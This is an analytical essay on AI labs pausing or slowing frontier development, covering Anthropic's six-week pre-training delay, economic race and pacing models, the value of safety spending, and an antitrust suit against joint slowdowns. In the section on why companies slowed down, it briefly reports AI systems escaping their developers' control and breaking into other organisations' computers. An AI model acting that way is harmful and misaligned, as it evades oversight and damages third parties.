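Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But he also wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of that time.

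The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. The speed of progress METR estimated is about twice that of a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before the acceleration, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of that year.

How much the 14-day rule slows development depends on how useful each new model is for research. Suppose the next generation takes 90 days if the newest model helps from the start, and research goes half as fast with the previous model. A 14-day wait then lengthens the work to 97 days, a 60-day wait to 120, and a 90-day wait to 135. If the new model speeds up research by only a tenth, a 14-day wait adds little more than one day. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is strongest, which is when Amodei wants development slowed, but 14 days is too short to slow it much.

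The longest delay Anthropic has reported was to the release of its model Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. If he is right about the lost lead, this was a larger sacrifice than the one in November, although it received less attention.

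### Who kept going?

While OpenAI paused in August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download and run, and that Meta can't withdraw if it proves dangerous. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is closer to letting each company decide for itself than to ignoring the danger.

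Chinese developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental model in August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026), and Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually 6 to 12 months behind American ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind races until it catches up, so these releases don't show that pacing has failed. A Chinese developer that caught up and kept racing would suggest that it had.

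President Trump opposes a slowdown. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not slow down. That same week, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. His government also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Without a law, competition authorities might treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News' article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Amodei's November essay asks Congress to let regulators block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. This would make pacing a legal requirement, even for companies that don't want to slow down. InfoCom's *Η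 OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would enforce its limits.

### Why did they slow down?

The need for better security is enough to explain at least part of Anthropic's delay. The company first disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its listing, and said the purpose was to protect its model weights from theft. Stolen weights would give a rival the results of years of spending, so Anthropic would want to prevent a theft even if it thought a catastrophe was impossible. Its alignment work suggests that it also had another motive. If security were the only reason, Anthropic would start pre-training once the weights were safe, whatever its alignment tests showed.

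Legal and reputational exposure fits the earlier pauses better. They came after AI systems had acted against outsiders or escaped their developers' control, and the companies used the time to repair safeguards. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because similar incidents led to different responses. KTVU reported that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke only of delaying a model. OpenAI's incident was also the most serious, so the different responses may partly reflect differences in severity.

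Like a company that fears lawsuits, a company that fears a catastrophe would pause after a public incident, because it would learn something about the hazard. If a near miss can be kept secret, a company that mainly fears lawsuits has little reason to pause, but one that fears a catastrophe has as much reason as if the public knew. Evaluators inside the company could see whether it paused, and outsiders could find out if the evaluators were allowed to tell them.

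Some critics see the November announcement as marketing for a newly listed company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes. The prospectus is also evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could bring legal penalties.

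A slowdown may also save money. Each new generation of models costs more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily if companies stop spending without limit. Anthropic's computing bills would help to test whether saving money was its motive. It probably wasn't if the company used the computing power reserved for pre-training on safety research, but it might have been if the company cancelled or postponed purchases. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested instead that Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

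David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that protect it from competitors. That motive might explain some of Anthropic's support for regulation, but not a delay that gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants the rules he proposes to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, though he leaves regulators to set the threshold. Sacks's case would be stronger if the rules also covered small developers.

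Companies may still sincerely fear catastrophe, but even a modest fear would be enough to justify a six-week delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical case, with a time unit of ten years, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year. Losing six weeks that it never makes up would lower all its later profits by about 2.3 percent, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than about 2.3 percentage points. For a firm whose progress doubles its profit every year, the loss is about 8 percent. The calculation is the same whether the firm fears a shared catastrophe or its own ruin.

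January may provide better evidence. If a rival has released a much stronger model by then and Anthropic's alignment results are still poor, extending the delay will be expensive. Fear of catastrophe would then be a more convincing explanation for waiting than it is now. If Anthropic instead starts training because the rival is ahead, the February policy will have predicted its conduct better than the November essay did.

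### How well do the models fit?

The companies' pauses depended less on rivals than their promises did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader will slow down while its rival races only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Otherwise, it needs some confidence that the rival will pace too. The pauses don't show that the hazard is above that cutoff, because a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than pacing permanently. Anthropic's pause also came after OpenAI had lost time in September, so waiting was less risky than it would have been in the summer.

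Anthropic's February policy is the opposite of what that model predicts. In the model, a developer far ahead would rather race than wait, because it would lose its whole lead by waiting. Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead. The policy makes sense if Anthropic would still be ahead when the pause ended, and it is closer to the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a developer far ahead can pause and still win.

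Amodei refuses to stop altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The commenter RogerDearnaley gives an example of this reasoning in his discussion of the November essay. If Anthropic thinks that fast development has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 percent in a rival's, stopping alone is a bad bet. In Tan's model, the same belief speeds up the race. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how it would realise this.

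In the models, restraint is also easier when rivals can see it, and companies have made some progress in making it visible. OpenAI published the perplexity of its internal language models, even though this shows competitors how advanced they are. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is e^ℓ, where ℓ is the average of −ln p and p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

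Rivals can't easily compare perplexities, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln p adds up to 1,000 for each. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's figures, pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress over that period came from later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the company's figures.

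Pauses are even harder to see. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original date for pre-training and will not see the day it begins. Evaluators inside the company could confirm both dates, but thezvi writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Rivals therefore mostly have to take each other's word that they have paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

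The timing of the pauses fits the models less well. A developer that knew where the safety threshold lay would slow down on reaching it, without waiting for an accident. OpenAI stopped after its safeguards had failed. Anthropic acted earlier in November, but OpenAI's incident was one of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down. The companies seem to be learning where the threshold is from accidents. The incidents also count against Tan's expectation that a limited disaster would hardly slow a race, because they slowed two of the leading developers, at least briefly.

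Learning this way works only if the first serious failures are survivable. It may also come too late for a short pause to be enough. If safety advances at a tenth of the top speed of development, six weeks of waiting make up for only about five days of racing beyond the safety threshold.

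## What does restraint cost, and can there be too much of it?

A six-week pause would do society very little harm, but slowing AI for years could do a lot. Better services and faster economic growth would arrive later. Some people would die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. A slowdown could also shield the leading companies from competition, or let a less careful rival take the lead. It is worthwhile only if it reduces risk enough to outweigh these harms, and a company that considers only its own profits will usually misjudge whether it does.

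### When does a firm stop too late or too early?

A developer that has no rival and faces only step risk stops when the growth rate of its profit, π′/π, falls to the hazard rate λ. A planner who cares about everyone would consider S instead of profit. S is the yearly benefit of AI to society, including what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A catastrophe would end S and might also destroy things that do not depend on AI, above all people's lives. B is the value of those things.

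If development stops, society receives S every year forever, which is worth S/r, and keeps B. Going on for a short time dt raises the yearly benefit by S′dt, worth S′dt/r, and carries a risk of λdt of losing S/r + B. The planner therefore continues while

S′/(S + rB) > λ,

and stops when the two sides are equal. The term rB is B expressed as a yearly amount.

The earlier developer, with a profit of 1 + t and a hazard of 0.1, stops at t = 9 after accepting a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. If customers gain as much as the developer earns, so that S = 2(1 + t), and rB is 10, the planner stops at t = 4, where the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. If rB were 18 or more, the planner would not start.

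The developer goes too far here only because it ignores B. It also ignores its customers' gains, but those grow at the same percentage rate as its profit, so counting them would not change when it stops. Restraint can be excessive only if the benefit to others grows at a higher percentage rate than profit.

Suppose that profit is still 1 + t but the benefit to society, S, is (1 + t)², because customers keep a growing share of it. The developer again stops at t = 9, even though another year would raise S by about 20 percent at a hazard of 10 percent. If B is zero, the planner would continue to t = 19 and accept an 85 percent chance of catastrophe.

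Setting B to zero makes sense if the catastrophe ends the AI industry and harms nothing else, as a permanent worldwide ban after an accident might. At t = 9, with a discount rate of 5 percent, AI services are worth 2,000. The developer has stopped too early only if B is less than 2,000, which means the catastrophe would destroy less value elsewhere than in AI services. That seems implausible for human extinction.

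Rivalry pushes firms further in the wrong direction. When two firms divide a fixed prize, as in the earlier example with logit shares, each gains by taking the other's customers, which raises π′/π without adding to S.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Jones gives a numerical example of the planner's problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their new level of consumption forever. Jones says he made up the 1 percent figure to illustrate the trade-off.

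His rule is to stop when

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the hazard, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. This is the planner's rule above with S measured in well-being. B is zero because well-being already includes the value of being alive.

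At v = 6, consumption growth of 10 percent raises well-being by 10/6, or 1.7 percent. That is worth a 1 percent risk of extinction but not a 2 percent risk, so at a hazard of 2 percent society should not use the AI at all. At 1 percent, society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Accepted chance of extinction |
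|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, well-being cannot exceed 7. The average American is already at 6, so no amount of money can raise their well-being by more than a sixth. Jones notes that economists mostly use values above 1, which make the planner cautious.

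People would disagree about how fast to develop AI even if they agreed about the danger. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year in exchange for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8 percent. Poor people therefore lose the most from restraint, provided that they would have shared in the growth.

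### What if AI would also lengthen lives?

In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once when society introduces the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
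| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth barely changes the answer when γ is 2 or 3, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Ordinary growth also lowers the acceptable risk. If consumption would otherwise stand still, unlimited consumption would justify a risk of 14 percent at γ = 2. Since consumption would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, the acceptable risk is half that.

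Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones explains that ordinary mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both take away years of life. He discounts the future at 1 percent a year before accounting for mortality. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant level of well-being worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, so nearly all of the 26.5 percent in the last row comes from longer lives.

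Caring more about the future can make the gamble look better or worse. Jones considers a much lower discount rate, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would live longer too. But those generations would lose almost nothing from refusing the gamble today if a later, safer AI could bring them the same longer lives.

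Jones says it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but he leaves this out of his model. An EA Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends his model to include pauses for safety work. After an August 2025 correction to its code, the post reports that pausing is optimal in some cases.

Jones's second model can also give the price of a delay. Suppose that introducing AI now carries a 4 percent risk of extinction, and that waiting a year lowers it. The wait is worthwhile if the risk falls by at least this much:

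| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |

Safety research that removed 3 percent of the remaining hazard each month would be enough in all four cases. Delay does real harm, and at γ = 2 most of that harm is the lives lost while waiting. But a one-year delay postpones the benefits by only a year, whereas a catastrophe ends them permanently.

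### How much should society pay for safety?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what people should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

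Only some of that money could be spent usefully. Jones's baseline case assumes that AI will pose a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

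Jones is far from sure of these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For example, if the baseline risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, any spending would cost more than it was worth.

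These calculations count only people alive today. If people also valued one future generation as large as the present one, the best share in the baseline case would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley also find in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes. They warn against relying on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction. In the planner's rule, longtermism would make B so large that development should never start.

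Jones's valuation is meant for safety spending, but it also limits what a slowdown should cost. If a slowdown lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth up to $10,000 per American, or about 12 percent of one year's GDP. A company that slows down receives almost none of that benefit. Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient and suggests, as one possibility, taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

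### What would customers lose?

If safety research needs computing power, someone has to give it up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how much customers would lose under a rule that caps the monthly hazard and delays no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed. The 12-month limit represents a rival that would need about a year to catch up.

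Gan follows a laboratory from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. It again gives half of that power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

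Gan measures the knowledge gained from safety research by the protection it gives. An amount Z multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−Z). To bring the final model below the ceiling, the laboratory needs Z to reach about 4.05. Even if it puts all its computing power into safety research, it can add at most 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

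He proposes that the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follow the full-speed path exactly one year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier will take an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

This policy satisfies both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had at full speed.

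If the regulator can be confident that safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder policy is enough. The laboratory learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Over five years customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of services, though they still lose about half over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss of services caused by restraint.

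Gan reports lost services and lost safety separately. But customers also lose their services in a catastrophe, so restraint is the better choice here even for someone who cares only about AI services. About 93 percent of the five-year value arrives after the first two years. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed, customers can expect at most 31 percent of the five-year value. Under the milder policy, they can expect about 88 percent.

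That conclusion depends on the 75 percent figure. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and nothing else in the scenario changed, customers could expect about 90 percent of the services at full speed, 95 percent under the milder policy, and at most 87 percent under the stricter one. The stricter policy would be too much restraint if only services mattered. It would still be well worth the lost services if the catastrophe killed people, because it would remove most of a 10 percent risk of death.

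The main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year that a rival would need to catch up, are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research either, and its value is inferred from two other judgments. The AI Futures Project thinks that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan assumes that such a regime works like a 12-month pause. Together, these imply that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

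### Is it better to pause early or late?

A month's pause lets researchers learn, but it also exposes everyone to the current model for another month. If the laboratory afterwards follows the path it would have taken anyway, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. At the start of Gan's scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A one-month pause would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

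Pausing becomes less valuable as development continues, because less hazard lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. Most of the danger in the scenario comes in the last three months, so a laboratory that waits for clear signs of danger could easily miss the period when a pause would help.

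The strongest reason to wait is that researchers may learn more from stronger models, as Bostrom expects, and that what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan compares these possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
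|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if both safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, pausing at the best time lowers the risk by only three percentage points compared with pausing at once. In this scenario, pausing too early is therefore a small mistake compared with pausing too late, which can make the pause useless.

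A ceiling on the hazard can narrow the choice further. For the case in the last row, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep both promises. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling.

### Can slowing down make a catastrophe more likely?

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down gives up services without producing any knowledge, and it can add risk. Gan considers a rule that permanently limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power. Under this rule, the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule lets capability researchers use only models that are many months old. It slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous,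 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 points.

An early pause can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing during it. In the scenario, the laboratory waits with a fairly safe first model while computing power keeps growing, so it later spends less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

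This benefit would shrink or disappear if haste made each step more dangerous, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. The AI Futures Project worries that this could happen after an international agreement ends. If the agreement had left a lot of computing power unused, development could then be very fast.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a fixed limit on capability research causes the same delay but leaves more risk, while a ceiling on the hazard still limits the risk at any moment but causes a longer delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that adopted the ceiling expecting a one-year delay could give up four years of progress or lose its lead.

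### What if a less careful rival takes the lead?

A lost lead matters for safety only if the rival is more dangerous. Suppose a careful leader's system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe today and a 5 percent risk after a year's delay, while a rival's system would carry a 30 percent risk. If the rival had no chance of finishing first without the delay, delaying reduces the overall risk as long as it gives the rival less than a 20 percent chance of doing so. If the rival's system carried only a 15 percent risk, delaying would reduce the overall risk as long as that chance stayed below 50 percent. Anyone who objects that a pause would hand the lead to China therefore needs to say how likely that is and how much more dangerous a Chinese system would be.

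President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Because of the same rivalry, former national security adviser Susan Rice wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Amodei would accept a global agreement only if the parties could verify it very reliably, or if it were so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival.

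His plan may also make such an agreement harder to reach. In his September essay, he said he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media dismissed the proposed slowdown as a reaction to Chinese competition. A wider lead gives American companies more time to be careful, but a country has little reason to join a slowdown that it expects others to use against it.

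### Would a slowdown entrench the leading companies?

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would keep them behind. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. In an industry-wide freeze, he argues, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leading company or close.

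Whether they are right depends on who has to slow down. A developer six months behind stays behind for as long as everyone stops, but catches up in a year if only the leaders slow to half speed. Amodei's proposed rules, which would exempt companies far from the frontier, would help Bellamy's institute at first but restrain it once it had nearly caught up.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", which he says would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and customers. That is a good reason to exempt smaller developers and let a public authority write the rules, but a weaker objection to slowing the leaders down. A rule that applied only to the leaders could still favour them if customers or regulators came to expect the same costly safety tests from smaller developers.

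The search company Perplexity advises scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. This is sensible, but Perplexity and Cohere also have commercial interests in the outcome, and a self-interested motive doesn't show that a rule is harmful. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, developers stop sooner when there are fewer competitors, so reduced competition could raise prices for customers while making everyone safer.

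### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable.

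The alleged agreement took place largely in public, through Amodei's September essay and supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

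The plaintiffs accept that development may need to slow down for safety, but they object to competitors making that decision together. They call this a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility, and argue that a competitive market leaves room for responsible conduct. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

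Competition can discourage restraint. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to many deaths. In most of the models of AI races, a company that slows down alone loses customers and removes only part of the danger. If companies cannot coordinate, some restraint that would benefit everyone will not happen.

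Subscribers would lose something from a joint slowdown, but probably little compared with the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, lowering a subscriber's chance of dying by one in 100,000 is worth $100 to that subscriber. A joint slowdown that lowered the risk by that much would break even if it made the subscription worth $100 less. This argument applies only to slowdowns that do reduce the risk. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to save money or keep prices high, so someone else would have to check that a slowdown makes people safer.

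Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman replied that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before they begin. That is plainly true of safety work and pauses that each company chooses for itself, which is how the companies have slowed down. But joint limits on the speed of progress are much closer to what the plaintiffs describe.

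The suit could also discourage restraint that needs no agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a believable public statement is sometimes enough to make a rival slow down too. If courts treat such statements as evidence of an illegal deal, executives will have reason to keep quiet, and their rivals will have less reason to expect restraint. A law that set the limits directly would avoid this problem, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for one.
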